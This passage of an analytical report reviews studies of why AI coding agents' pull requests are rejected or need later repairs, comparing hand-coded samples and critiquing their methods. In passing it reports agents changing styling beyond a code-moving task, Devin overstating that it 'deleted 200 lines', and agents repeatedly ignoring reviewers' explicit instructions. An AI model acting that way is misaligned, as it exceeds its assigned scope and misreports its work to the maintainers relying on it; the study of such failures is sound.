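| Circumstances | Another solution chosen 11, submitted only to run automatic checks 5, obsolete 3, inactive 2, merge conflicts 1 | 22 | 67% |
| Wrong or unrequested change | Too large 3, no added value 1, not in the community's interest 1 | 5 | 15% |
| Project conventions | Poor design 2, needless complexity 1, no confidence in AI-generated code 1 | 4 | 12% |
| Defective code | Introduced bugs or broke compatibility 1 | 1 | 3% |
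| Unclear | Ambiguous comments 1 | 1 | 3% |
| No stated reason | No feedback 59 | 59 | |

One of the wrong changes was a performance improvement for Mattermost, a workplace chat program. The maintainers judged it technically correct but closed it because it did not address the bottlenecks that slowed the program down. Avoiding this mistake would have required measuring the program first, or asking people who knew where it was slow, rather than testing the code more. Reviewers of MaiBot, another project, cited its policy document and decided that a large-scale change brought too little benefit to justify including it.

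The convention cases include a pull request to ZenML, a tool for building machine-learning systems, in which Claude bypassed the project's own mechanism for converting data into a storable form. Such code can work and still leave the project with two ways of doing the same thing. In the case filed under "no confidence", a contributor to the database program Beekeeper Studio withdrew the pull request because of doubts about validating Claude's output. The table places this case under conventions on the view that projects expect contributors to vouch for their code, but it could equally count as a circumstance.

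The only pull request whose rejection the researchers attributed to a bug came from a repository of testing tools for PyTorch, the machine-learning library. The person who closed it commented that the code was "badly extracted" and complained of "some hallucinations, new CSS changes" and a broken interface. CSS controls a page's appearance, so the agent probably also overreached, perhaps by changing the styling when its job was only to move code.

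Circumstances account for two-thirds of the explained rejections, but that share depends heavily on the 11 cases in which a project or contributor chose another solution. In one, the Mattermost team wrote that it was "for now solving the underlying question in a different way". The team may have had a better idea, or it may have disliked Claude's approach. If all 11 were judgements on the agent's approach, the share for circumstances would fall to one-third.

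Some defects may also have been counted under other rejection reasons. The two "inactive" pull requests both had unresolved objections to their code. In one, the contributor never answered concerns about the implementation, and an automatic rule closed it. In the other, a reviewer was waiting for the contributor to address specific feedback. To motivate the study, the paper also describes a case in the phpstan-shopware project, where a reviewer found a problem in the generated code and the author replied that the change was unusable. The only case counted as a bug is the PyTorch one, so the researchers must have either assigned the phpstan-shopware case a different reason or left it out of the matched sample.

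Two of the researchers classified the 92 rejections independently and agreed on 68.5% of them, disagreeing on 29. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49, conventionally called "moderate". Only 33 rejections ended up with any explanation, so the researchers must have disagreed about many of those, or about whether an explanation existed. With different readers, a category with one or two members could easily have had none or four. The broad result, that most closures have no explanation and few of the others mention a bug, is more reliable than the count in any single category.

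The researchers did not classify the 51 rejected human pull requests, so the matched comparison covers merge and revision rates but not whether the same developers' own pull requests were rejected for different reasons. The older human baseline from Gousios and colleagues comes from other projects and a different period.

### Repairs before merging

The 214 merged agent pull requests with later commits give much more evidence about the code. Two of the researchers read the commits and labelled them by purpose. A pull request could receive several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

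| Purpose of later commits | Pull requests | Share of 214 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 102 | 47.7% | Failed file operations now stop the program instead of only producing a warning |
| Documentation | 62 | 29.0% | Removal of installation instructions that the change had made obsolete |
| Restructuring | 58 | 27.1% | Duplicated start-up code moved into one shared module |
| Style | 50 | 23.4% | Unused imports removed and the others put in order |
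| Housekeeping | 45 | 21.0% | A version number raised for a new release |
| Tests | 35 | 16.4% | New tests for detecting graphics cards |
| New features | 33 | 15.4% | Support for review comments that span several lines |
| Build configuration | 30 | 14.0% | A style checker updated to work with a newer version of the Go language |
| CI | 15 | 7.0% | A script to keep version numbers consistent |
| Performance | 3 | 1.4% | A way to avoid serving out-of-date data from storage |

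The bug fixes often dealt with errors that the program had wrongly ignored. In qlty, a tool for checking code quality, Claude had written code that kept running after certain file operations failed. If such a program cannot write half of its output, it may continue with corrupted data and report success. A test that covers only the normal case would not catch this.

Documentation, restructuring, style and tests mostly concern the project's conventions. Watanabe and colleagues add the documentation and style shares to get 52.4%, which they treat as work that ordinary benchmarks overlook. A pull request can have both labels, so the true share is between 29.0% and 52.4%. Many of these changes had to fit the project better before it merged them, whether or not the code already worked.

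The new features are harder to interpret. In GitHub's server for connecting AI tools to its site, Claude had written a basic function for reviewing pull requests, and a later commit allowed comments on several lines at once. Claude may have built less than the developer wanted, or the developer may have thought of the addition after seeing the first version. The version number change in the housekeeping row is similarly unclear, because updating the number is part of preparing a release and may never have been in Claude's instructions.

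Claude also did some of the repairs. It is named as co-author on at least one later commit in 88 of the 214 pull requests (41.1%), and on 298 of the 873 later commits (34.1%). The paper often describes the later commits as the work of human reviewers, but its method doesn't separate reviewers from the developer who submitted the pull request. Many of these changes may have been made by one person and one agent improving their own work before anyone else looked at it.

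The researchers agreed on 64.1% of the labels before discussing the rest. They did not label the later commits on human pull requests, and people often fix bugs in their own pull requests too, so the 47.7% figure is not evidence that Claude's code needed more bug fixes than its users' code.

### Why defects appear in the repairs and not in the rejections

Later commits fixed bugs in 102 of the 475 merged pull requests, or 21%. The researchers attributed only one of the 92 rejections to a bug. A plausible explanation is that bugs seldom determine whether a pull request is merged. If the project wants the change, someone can fix the code, or ask Claude to, and then merge it. Fixing the code doesn't help if the project doesn't want the feature or a colleague has already solved the problem. Rejected pull requests would then mostly have problems that people could not or would not fix.

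Differences in the evidence explain some of this contrast, though. The researchers could identify a bug fix from the commit itself, without a written explanation. They needed a comment to learn why a pull request was closed, and 59 closed pull requests had none. If a third of those 59 were closed after someone found a bug, defects would be about as common among the rejections as all the known circumstances combined.

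The bug-fix label may also overstate how often Claude's code was defective, because it covers commits that fix faults anywhere in the project's code. Nearly a third of the agent pull requests were meant to fix bugs, and a second commit that continued that work would get the same label as one that corrected Claude's mistake.

Research on review comments gives some support to both readings. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes work by Haider and Zimmermann, who sorted 19,450 comments on lines of code in 3,177 agent pull requests into 12 themes. According to the summary in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, the most common theme was whether the code worked correctly, followed by restructuring, documentation and style, the same four concerns that lead the list of repairs. But that summary also mentions a classification by Hindi and colleagues in which functional failures dominate among rejected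 agent pull requests that had review comments. This conflicts with Watanabe and colleagues' finding of only one bug among their rejections. Pull requests with comments on their code may over-represent defects, because a maintainer who doesn't want a feature has little reason to review it line by line.

All of Watanabe and colleagues' agent pull requests predate the Claude 4 models of May 2025. Some came from people trying out a new tool, including one who wrote, "I wanted to try Claude Code". Later models are much better at programming, so the share of pull requests that need bug fixes has probably fallen. Better programming does less to prevent pull requests that duplicate another change or that the project has decided against, so rejections for these reasons are more likely to have persisted.

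### What reviewers write on agent and human pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agent and human pull requests from the same repositories. Among pull requests that received a review, people alone reviewed 8.1% of the agent ones and 25.2% of the human ones. Commands to an agent made up 25.9% of people's comments on agent pull requests, compared with 1.6% on human ones. A reviewer who tells an agent to rename a variable is partly objecting to the code and partly using the agent to revise it. Counting such comments as criticism would exaggerate how much reviewers disliked the agent's work, but ignoring them would miss some of the corrections.

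*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Watanabe and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of later commits. Both findings can be right, because a round of review may consist of questions that lead to no commit, and a developer may make several commits without a review.

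Some comments show what an agent overlooked. In a project called em, an agent changed swapParent.ts, and the reviewer's entire comment was, "Use rootedParentOf util function." The agent's code may have worked, but the project already had a function for part of the job, in a file the agent had not touched.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change*, published in October 2026, measures how often review comments name existing code outside the files that the pull request changed. An automatic tool picks out the files, functions and other named items in each comment and looks them up in the repository as it stood before the change. The analysis covers only comments that open a discussion about a line of code, and excludes comments by the pull request's own author and commands addressed to an agent. In the 1,845 repositories with comments on both agent and human pull requests, 6.5% of comments on agent pull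 requests named such code, compared with 4.3% on human ones.

That difference may come entirely from the tool. In a check of 600 comments, it found an estimated 59.3% of the true references on agent pull requests but only 38.8% on human ones. Correcting each figure for missed and mistaken references gives about 9% for both groups. The correction is rough because it relies on only 21 missed references. The human figure could be from about 5% to 15% across the plausible range of the tool's accuracy on human pull requests. The uncorrected gap is therefore poor evidence that agents overlook existing code more often than people do.

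The study also tested whether agents fall further behind in larger repositories, where there is more code to overlook. Its model predicts that the share of comments naming outside code rises from 3.1% in fairly small repositories to 6.7% in fairly large ones for agent pull requests, and from 3.4% to 5.8% for human ones. The slightly steeper rise for agents disappears in some versions of the analysis, so it doesn't establish a specific weakness in agents. Developers may also be compensating for what agents overlook. Over half of the comments on agent work concern pull requests that a developer opened under their own account, and that developer may have told the agent about existing code before submitting the pull request.

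Watanabe and colleagues recommend writing a project's conventions into a file that the agent reads, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. The October study found no sign that such files reduce the need for pointers. In repositories of average size, the odds that a comment named outside code were 34% higher when the agent's instruction file was present. The files probably did not cause this, since projects with elaborate conventions have more reason to write them down and to insist on them in review. Comparing the same project before and after it adds a file would be a better test. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Arabat and Sayagh made this kind of comparison and found that the merge rate rose in some projects and fell in others.

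## Reasons for rejection in three hand-coded samples

Watanabe and colleagues could explain only 33 rejections, all from one agent's work in early 2025. Three other teams have read larger samples from the curated part of AIDev. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected pull requests of every kind from all five agents. Abujadallah and colleagues read 306 rejected bug fixes from every agent except Codex. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, read 326 rejected bug fixes from all five agents.

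All three teams attributed many rejections to defective code, whereas Watanabe and colleagues had found only one such case. The three teams attributed far fewer to changes that the project did not want. Both results depend on what the researchers counted as a reason for rejection.

### How researchers code rejections by hand

GitHub does not require anyone to give a reason for closing a pull request, so researchers who want one have to read the comments, code and test results and then choose a label. They call this labeling "coding".

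Thousands of pull requests are too many to read this way, so each team drew a random sample. Abujadallah and colleagues started from 1,497 rejected fixes and calculated that a sample of 306 would give a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. If they repeated the draw many times, a label's share of the sample would fall within five points of its share of all 1,497 about 19 times in 20. The margin accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for wrong labels.

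Ehsani and colleagues sampled each agent separately to get enough cases for all five. If Claude Code and Cursor make up a larger share of the sample than of the rejections in AIDev, the sample's totals describe a more even mix of agents than AIDev contains.

Researchers usually develop the list of labels from the pull requests they read. In Ehsani et al., two researchers independently read the same 50 pull requests and recorded the primary reason for each rejection. They grouped the recurring reasons into three levels, covering problems with the code, the pull request as a whole, and the review. After discussing their disagreements, they revised the list and added a fourth level for the agent's behavior, such as ignoring a reviewer's instructions. They then tried the new list on another 50 pull requests.

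To measure how well two readers agree, all three teams used Cohen's kappa. Counting matching labels is not enough, because two people who guess will sometimes match. As Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, kappa is the proportion of agreement that remains once chance agreement has been removed:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two readers sort 100 pull requests into "broken" and "other", and each puts 20 in "broken". If they assigned those labels at random, they would match on about 4 broken cases and 64 others, or 68 in all. If they match on 84, that is 16 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 32 more, so kappa is only 0.5 even though they agree on 84% of the pull requests.

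Ehsani and colleagues' kappa was 0.55 in the first round and 0.91 after they revised the list. They had good reason to revise it, since McHugh's guide to kappa, which they cite, advises placing little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60. The improvement is too large to be luck, but the 0.91 probably overstates how well the readers would agree on new cases, because it covers all 100 pull requests, including the 50 they had already discussed. The readers then divided the remaining 500 between them, so only one person read each of those, and there is no agreement figure for five-sixths of the sample.

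In Abujadallah and colleagues' study, two readers each labelled all 306 fixes. They disagreed on 93, which a third researcher helped to settle. Their kappa was 0.605, which implies that they would have matched on about 23% by chance. Abujadallah and colleagues call this agreement "substantial", but the kappa is only just above McHugh's threshold. McHugh also recommends reporting plain percentage agreement, since trained readers seldom guess and kappa may overcorrect for chance. Here that figure is 70%, below the 80% that many textbooks treat as a minimum.

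Alam and colleagues' readers first labelled 20 pull requests together to agree on their criteria, and left those out of the sample. Each reader then labelled all 326 pull requests in the sample alone. Agreement between readers, measured by kappa, was 0.82. The work took about 100 person-hours, or roughly nine minutes per pull request for each reader.

High agreement does not make the labels correct. If two readers have agreed to treat a failed check as the reason for a rejection, their labels will match almost every time, even when the maintainer closed the pull request for another reason. The readers in all three studies were researchers working from the public record.

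Cohen's kappa also requires exactly one label for each case. A maintainer might close a pull request because it fails its tests and because the project never wanted the feature, but the person labelling it has to pick one reason. Failed tests are easier to see than unspoken lack of interest, so a one-label rule probably favours the label for defective code. Moons and Vandervieren describe versions of kappa that allow several labels. A study using such a version could count how often unwanted changes were also broken.

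### Rejections of every kind

Ehsani and colleagues could still open 562 of their 600 pull requests, and in 228 of these they found no meaningful human involvement before closure. They call this reviewer abandonment and write that it accounts for a majority of rejections, although 228 is only 41% of 562. Some maintainers may have read the code and closed the pull request without commenting, so these cases belong under "no stated reason". The table sorts the other 334.

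| Group | Categories in Ehsani and colleagues, with their counts | Rejections | Share of 334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Duplicate 142, non-functional 13 | 155 | 46% |
| Defective code | Failed CI checks or tests 99, incorrect 19, incomplete 15 | 133 | 40% |
| Wrong or unrequested change | Unwanted feature 24, reviewers' instructions not followed 9, misdescribed task 7 | 40 | 12% |
| Project conventions | Licence problems 4, wrong branch 2 | 6 | 2% |

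The duplicates are pull requests where a maintainer pointed to another one that made the same change. In pygraphistry, a network visualisation tool, a maintainer closed one because another "consolidates all GFQL code changes into a single PR", so the agent's code may well have entered the project that way. A duplicate is, if anything, evidence that the project wanted the change, so it doesn't show that the agent misunderstood what the project needed. It does suggest that somebody should have searched the open pull requests first, and Ehsani and colleagues recommend that agents learn to do so.

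"Non-functional" covers pull requests that contained only setup or configuration, often because someone was trying something out. One was titled "testing DO NOT MERGE".

Reviewers were blunter about defective code. One wrote that changes to a billing test were "entirely wrong". In one of the misdescribed tasks, a maintainer of Microsoft's C++ tools for the editor VS Code could not tell what a pull request was for and added that "it doesn't look like it belongs in our repo". In another project, a reviewer swore at Devin over its claim to have "deleted 200 lines". This was one of the nine cases in which an agent kept failing to do what a reviewer had explicitly asked.

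In one licence case, the project asked for a signed Contributor License Agreement, a contract that sets out the project's rights to the code. An agent can't sign such a contract, so a person has to take responsibility for the submission.

Excluding the rejections due to circumstances leaves 179. Of these, 46 (26%) were for wrong changes or breaches of convention, and the rest were for defective code.

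### Moving the doubtful cases

That 26% rests on several debatable placements. The next table recalculates it under different assumptions, each applied on its own.

| Assumption | Wrong changes and conventions | All rejections except circumstances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted as above | 46 | 179 | 26% |
| All 19 "incorrect" cases solved the wrong problem | 65 | 179 | 36% |
| Half of the 24 "unwanted features" were really superseded | 34 | 167 | 20% |
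| None of the 99 failed checks was the reason for closing | 46 | 80 | 58% |

Ehsani and colleagues define an incorrect implementation as one that is technically wrong or "solves the wrong problem" despite a correct description of the task. The published counts don't separate these two failures, but even if all 19 incorrect implementations had solved the wrong problem, defective code would still account for nearly two-thirds of the 179.

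The label "unwanted feature" is also applied loosely. One comment quoted to illustrate it, "Too old already superseded by more recent pushes", is about timing. In another, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs", the reviewer objected to the size of the change and may have wanted what was in it.

The complaint about size came from BMad Method, a project that supplies instructions for AI agents. Its guide, *Contributing to this project*, sets a maximum of 800 changed lines and asks for one feature or fix per pull request. The guide may be newer than the rejection. If the limit already existed, the agent or its user broke a written convention, and the case should move from one group to the other without changing the 26%. The guide explains that the maintainer doesn't want people to waste time on a large contribution that turns out to conflict with other plans, so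 size and unwanted content are hard to separate even in the project's own rules.

The failed checks matter most. Ehsani and colleagues count a pull request in this category if the agent's changes caused a check to fail, even if nobody gave the failure as the reason for closing it. They write that reviewers pointed out such failures "at times", so in other cases the people coding the sample must have inferred the reason from the check. A failed check may also be a result of the rejection rather than its cause, as in the regression on merge rates. In one of their examples, a reviewer told Copilot to fix the merge conflicts or close the pull request. This isn't clearly a code failure, because merge conflicts arise when two people change the same lines and can appear after an agent has submitted code that worked.

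At least some of the 99 failures very likely influenced the decision. If about half of them did, the share for wrong changes and conventions would be around 35%. The sample is enough to conclude that defective code was a common reason for rejection, and probably more common than misread intent, but not to give a precise ratio between them.

The same weakness affects the agent failures that Peralta and colleagues counted, which make up 53% of their explained rejections.

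### Two samples of rejected bug fixes

Alam and colleagues drew their 326 cases from the 2,113 rejected bug fixes in the curated data. Abujadallah and colleagues excluded the 616 Codex fixes because they could not reliably tell what Codex had contributed to them, which left 1,497. They report that people rejected 46.4% of agents' closed fixes, but the rate is 28.6% with Codex included.

Since both teams drew from the same pool, about 47 pull requests should appear in both samples by chance. Comparing the two teams' labels for these would be a good test of the method, but that can't be done from the published totals.

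The table sorts both samples into the five groups.

| Group | Categories in Abujadallah and colleagues | Rejections | Categories in Alam and colleagues | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Inactive 53, agent failure 23, superseded 18, wrong approach 8, rate limit 3, architecture changed 1, test 1 | 107 | Resolved by another pull request 72, inactive 30, low priority or obsolete 26, other 10 | 138 |
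| Defective code | CI failure 21, incorrect 17, insufficient 2, breaking change 1 | 41 | Failed tests 59, incorrect or incomplete 50, failed deployment 10, failed build 7 | 126 |
| Wrong or unrequested change | Low priority 3, misunderstood requirements 2 | 5 | Rejected after review and revision 16 | 16 |
| Project conventions | Wrong repository 2 | 2 | None | 0 |
| No stated reason | No clear reason 151 | 151 | Review not completed 18, no review 15, no explanation 13 | 46 |

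In Abujadallah and colleagues' sample, circumstances account for 69% of the explained rejections and defective code for 26%. In Alam and colleagues' sample, the shares are 49% and 45%.

This report groups "wrong approach" under circumstances because Abujadallah and colleagues apply it to fixes that people closed because they had solved the problem another way. In one case, a maintainer told Copilot that the project "went a different way". The category is almost the same as "another solution chosen" in the Claude Code sample, which is also grouped under circumstances.

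The 26 cases of agent failure and rate limits mostly involve problems with the agent's service. In one, a developer closed the pull request because Devin was unreachable. In another, Copilot had reached its request limit. Some pull requests in this category have no commits, and the median number of changed lines is zero. These are failures of the product, but a maintainer who closes an empty pull request has not judged any code.

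Inactivity is the largest specific reason for rejection in Abujadallah and colleagues' sample, with 53 cases. They group it under the relevance of the fix and conclude that relevance is the most common reason for rejection. But a fix isn't necessarily irrelevant because a rule automatically closed its pull request after a week of silence. Nakashima and colleagues found that Devin withdraws its own inactive pull requests, and Devin wrote 27 of the 30 inactive ones in Alam and colleagues' sample. A pull request could therefore be counted as rejected because the maintainer was away and never saw the fix.

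Ehsani and colleagues would have counted most inactive cases among their 228 abandoned pull requests. Removing these cases from the other two samples makes the three easier to compare. Defective code then accounts for 40% of explained rejections in the samples from Ehsani and colleagues and from Abujadallah and colleagues, and 50% in the sample from Alam and colleagues.

Codex probably explains Alam and colleagues' higher figure for failed tests. It wrote 50 of the 59 fixes whose rejection they attribute to failed tests, and Abujadallah and colleagues excluded it from their sample. Alam and colleagues write that reviewers explicitly named the failing tests in these cases. But Nakashima and colleagues found that Codex's rejected pull requests were especially likely to lack an explanation, so the people who coded Alam and colleagues' sample may sometimes have relied on the test results instead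 of reviewers' comments.

The breakdown by agent in Alam and colleagues' study also needs caution, because some of its rows and columns don't add up. It lists 50 fixes by Devin, but a random sample of 326 should contain about 104, since Devin wrote 675 of the 2,113 rejected fixes. If the sample really does under-represent Devin, it also under-represents rejections for inactivity.

The two bug-fix samples differ most in the share of unexplained cases, which is 49% for Abujadallah and colleagues and 14% for Alam and colleagues. Alam and colleagues followed the links from each pull request to the bug report and checked whether another merged pull request had resolved the bug. They found 72 such cases, or 22%. Abujadallah and colleagues also looked beyond the comments, but classed only 18 fixes, or 6%, as superseded. If the true rate in their sample was also 22%, about 50 more of their cases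 were superseded, and many of those are probably among the 151 with no clear reason.

Even when a rejected pull request can be linked to the change that replaced it, there is some doubt about why the maintainers preferred the other change. In Orleans, a framework for programs that run across many computers, an agent fixed an error with one type of data. Maintainers closed that fix after merging a pull request that improved support for a family of related types. The other change may have been ready first, or the agent may have read the bug report too narrowly and patched one symptom of a wider problem. Alam and colleagues count the case as resolved elsewhere.

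If rejections due to circumstances are left out, wrong changes and breaches of convention make up 7 of 48 rejections (15%) in Abujadallah and colleagues' sample. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 7% to 27%. Counting the eight "wrong approach" cases as misread intent would raise the share to 27%.

In Alam and colleagues' sample, unwanted changes make up 16 of 142 cases, or 11%. Maintainers turned down these 16 fixes even though the agent had responded to their feedback. One fix made the program reread its configuration file whenever a user restarted a task, and the maintainers closed it after several rounds of review. Counting these fixes as unwanted assumes that the code worked by then and that the maintainers still didn't want it. If they should count as unexplained instead, the share falls to zero. If all 26 "low priority or obsolete" fixes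 were unwanted, it rises to 25%.

Neither study has many labels for conventions. Alam and colleagues' list has no category for style, missing tests or design, so a fix that failed a formatting check would have counted as a test or build failure. Rejections over conventions may therefore be nearly absent from both samples as much because of the labels as because of the agents' behaviour.

Fixes rejected for relevance still took up people's time. Abujadallah and colleagues found that they received a median of three comments, compared with two for merged fixes. Fixes rejected over their implementation changed a median of 103 lines, which someone had to read to find that the fix was inadequate. The researchers advise developers to avoid using agents for low-priority bugs, but only three of the 306 rejections they studied were attributed to low priority. Their advice to tell agents how to run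 the project's tests has better support, since 41 rejections involved code that failed, broke something or did not do the job.

### Why bug fixes should cause fewer disputes

Abujadallah and colleagues chose bug fixes partly because they expected fewer arguments about preferences. A bug fix restores behaviour that people already agree the program should have. For example, few people would defend a calendar that loses the time zone when exporting an event, and a reviewer can check the fix by exporting one. Bug fixes also tend to be narrow tasks that end when the fault is gone.

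A new feature has no such standard. Somebody has to decide whether the calendar should also display phases of the moon, and the answer depends on who uses it, what else the team has planned and who will maintain the code in five years.

The counts fit this expectation. Wrong changes and breaches of convention account for 26% of the relevant rejections in Ehsani and colleagues' mixed sample, compared with 15% and 11% in the two samples of fixes. Bug fixes were 29% of all rejections in the curated data, so the mixed sample presumably contains many of them, and a sample of only features might show a wider gap. But the plausible ranges overlap. The mixed sample's share could be as low as 20%, and either of the others could be 25% or more. The teams also used different categories, which could produce a gap this large without any real difference between fixes and features.

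Merge rates also don't show whether new features cause more disputes than bug fixes. If they did, one would expect features to be merged less often, but in AIDev, agents' features had a higher merge rate than their fixes. Most of that difference comes from the mix of agents, because Codex wrote 69% of the features but 54% of the fixes. Among individual agents, only Devin had a lower merge rate for fixes than for features.

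Fixes are also more likely than features to duplicate other pull requests. When a bug annoys many users, several people may try to fix it at the same time, but the project needs only one fix. This could lower the merge rate for fixes even if every maintainer agreed that the bug needed fixing.

People can disagree about intent even in bug fixes. They may dispute whether the behaviour is a fault, whether it matters enough to risk a change, or whether to patch the symptom or redesign the part that caused it. A bug report often leaves that last choice open, so a maintainer may reject an agent's small patch that passes every test and redesign the part instead.

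## Pull requests closed without a stated reason

In the two samples of bug fixes, 14% and 49% of rejections were unexplained. In samples covering every kind of change, Nakashima and colleagues could not explain 69% of the agent rejections they read, and Peralta and colleagues could not explain 33% of theirs. Both teams used AIDev. The difference affects any estimate of how many rejections are due to broken code, because Nakashima's team attributed about 1% of agent rejections to defects and Peralta's attributed 36% to failures by the agent.

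### Reasons found in review discussions

Nakashima and colleagues examined 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from human developers. The curated data contain only 109 rejected Claude Code pull requests, so that group is complete and the other five are random samples. Two readers independently read each discussion and chose one primary reason for the rejection, using the categories from the earlier Claude Code study and four new ones. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not report a kappa.

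No explanation was found for 444 of the 654 closures (67.9%). The share was 69.0% for agents' pull requests and 62.4% for humans', a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The agent figure gives all five agents equal weight. Weighting each by its number of rejections in the curated data raises the figure to about 72%.

The table sorts their categories into the five groups, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

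| Group | Categories in Nakashima and colleagues, with their counts for agents | Agents (545) | Humans (109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Another solution chosen 50, inactive 41, experiment 16, obsolete 4, merge conflicts 4, agent lacked access to information 2, submitted only to run checks 1 | 118 | 29 |
| Wrong or unrequested change | Too large 8, no added value 6, not in the community's interest 4, deferred 2 | 20 | 3 |
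| Project conventions | Wrong branch or repository 10, poor design 5, needless complexity 1, no confidence in AI-generated code 1 | 17 | 8 |
| Defective code | Introduced bugs or broke compatibility 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Unclear | Ambiguous comments 8 | 8 | 0 |
| No stated reason | No feedback 376 | 376 | 68 |

Circumstances account for about 70% of the explained rejections for both agents and humans. Excluding these and the unclear cases leaves 43 agent rejections, of which 37 concern wrong changes or conventions and only 6 concern defects. In Ehsani and colleagues' mixed sample, defects made up nearly three-quarters of the rejections that remained after the same exclusions.

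Pull requests closed with a stated reason may not be typical of the rest. Reviewers objected to the design of 6 of the 109 human pull requests but only 5 of the 545 agent ones. Agents may have proposed fewer poor designs. But reviewers have more reason to explain a design problem to a colleague than to an agent, because the colleague may remember it next time. If reviewers close an agent's badly designed change without comment, it is counted in the last row of the table.

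Often there may be nobody to explain the decision to, because the developer who closes the pull request also started the agent. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters had themselves merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. Decisions can also be quick. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that the median time to merge or close a pull request was under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. The quick Codex decisions are consistent with its high share of unexplained closures (82.6%), but Copilot's share is almost the same (80.7%) despite slower decisions.

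A newer dataset shows a similar share of rejections without a clear reason. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* covers pull requests opened up to May 2026. A GPT-6 model read each pull request's description and event record to assign reasons to 38,262 rejections, and the researchers corrected the totals using a human audit. They estimate that 75.4% of rejections had no clear reason when the pull request identified an agent, compared with 54.0% when only the commits did and 41.9% when there was no trace of an agent.

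The human figure was 64.0% before the audit, close to the 62.4% in AIDev. It fell mainly because the auditor recognised many pull requests that their authors had never meant to merge. The correction is uncertain, since the interval for that category is 14.5% to 42.9%, but it suggests that some closures look unexplained only because the reader missed signs of the reason.

### Reasons that appeared only for agents

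Seven of the categories contain agent pull requests but no human ones. Nakashima and colleagues describe them as rejection reasons specific to agents, but together they cover only 28 of the 545 agent cases. One of the seven, "unclear", is not a reason. Three others, "no added value", "deferred" and "needless complexity", can also apply to human pull requests. Gousios and colleagues found superfluous and deferred human pull requests years earlier.

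The agent sample is also five times as large as the human one, so rare reasons are more likely to appear in it. Excessive size is the most common of the seven, with eight cases. Even if it were just as common among human rejections, a sample of 109 would contain no cases of it about one time in five.

Seven of the eight oversized pull requests came from Claude Code. In one, from the giselle project, the contributor apologised for the size and promised to "break this down into several smaller ones", and may well have resubmitted the change in pieces. A rejection for size can therefore be a request to split up the work, although the agent or its user still misjudged how much a reviewer could handle at once.

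The single case of distrust comes from GRDB.swift, a database library for Apple's Swift language. The owner criticised changes generated by Claude Code and created a "SLOP" label to "name and shame such contributions". One case in 545 is too little evidence to show how often distrust leads to rejection. A maintainer who distrusts AI-generated code can close a pull request without saying so, and *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) can count reasons only where somebody has flagged the work.

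The category most clearly tied to agents contains only two pull requests, both from Copilot. In each, the developer had assigned a task that required information the agent could not access, such as private data or code in another repository, so better programming would not have helped.

### How Devin closes its own pull requests

Inactivity accounts for 35 of the 109 Devin rejections (32.1%), compared with 6 among the other four agents combined and 3 among humans. In Capgo, a tool for updating mobile apps, Devin closed one pull request with the comment "Closing due to inactivity for more than 7 days". The Devin (2025) release notes for 19 March 2025 mention a setting that lets users choose when Devin closes inactive pull requests.

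A week is short by the standards of open-source projects. Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* that GitHub's Stale bot, which many projects use to clear out old work, marks a pull request as stale after 60 days of inactivity and closes it after another 7.

Pull requests also become inactive for different reasons. Rahman, Akter and colleagues studied 14,234 stalled pull requests in 19 projects that use the Stale bot. General comments mostly pointed to late feedback or uncertainty about who should act next, but comments on the code showed that many pull requests had stalled because of failing checks, configuration problems or incompatible components. An automatic closing message does not show whether a change was unwanted, broken or never read.

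Devin's message also makes its rejections look better explained than they are. Nakashima and colleagues count 49.5% of them as unexplained, far below the figures for Codex, Cursor and Copilot. Adding the 35 inactive cases raises Devin's share to 81.7%, within about a point of the other three. People may therefore have been just as silent about Devin's work, since the explanation in those 35 cases came from Devin and doesn't show what they thought of the code.

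Agents can now automatically close other people's pull requests as well as their own. Devin's *Stale PR Cleanup*, a template for a weekly task, has the agent look through a team's idle pull requests. The agent can remind the author, update the branch to match the latest code or close the request. In datasets that include teams using this template, an agent will have given the reason for some rejections of human work.

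### Filtering out silent closures

Researchers waste time when they read hundreds of discussions and most contain no reason for the closure. Nakashima and colleagues therefore looked for simple rules that could filter out unexplained closures before anyone reads them. They tested three signs: the pull request was closed by its author, it was closed quickly, or the person who closed it had never commented.

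They recommend two combinations. One removes pull requests that their authors closed within 7 days, and the other removes those closed within 45 days by someone who hadn't commented. The table gives the approximate effect of each, calculated from the published accuracy scores.

| Rule | Unexplained cases removed | Explained cases lost | Unexplained share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 68% |
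| Closed by the author within 7 days | 80% | 42% | 42% |
| Closed within 45 days without a comment from the closer | 52% | 3% | 51% |

The first rule removes more of the pull requests closed without a stated reason, but it also removes two-fifths of the useful cases, probably not at random. Developers often close their own experiments and oversized submissions within days, so a filtered sample would contain too few of both. The second rule is safer, but Nakashima and colleagues chose the time limits using the same 654 pull requests they used to measure accuracy, so both rules may perform worse on new data.

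Filtering also cannot recover the missing reasons. If a study excludes pull requests closed without a stated reason, the share of defects it reports applies only to explained rejections.

### How many rejections were failures by the agent

Peralta and colleagues sorted 353 rejected pull requests into 126 agent failures (35.7%), 110 workflow cases (31.2%) and 117 unknown cases (33.1%). Two people read each one, with agreement (kappa) of about 0.90, and put ambiguous ones in the unknown class. An agent failure had to be an observable technical failure, so a working feature that the project did not want has no obvious place in either of the first two classes.

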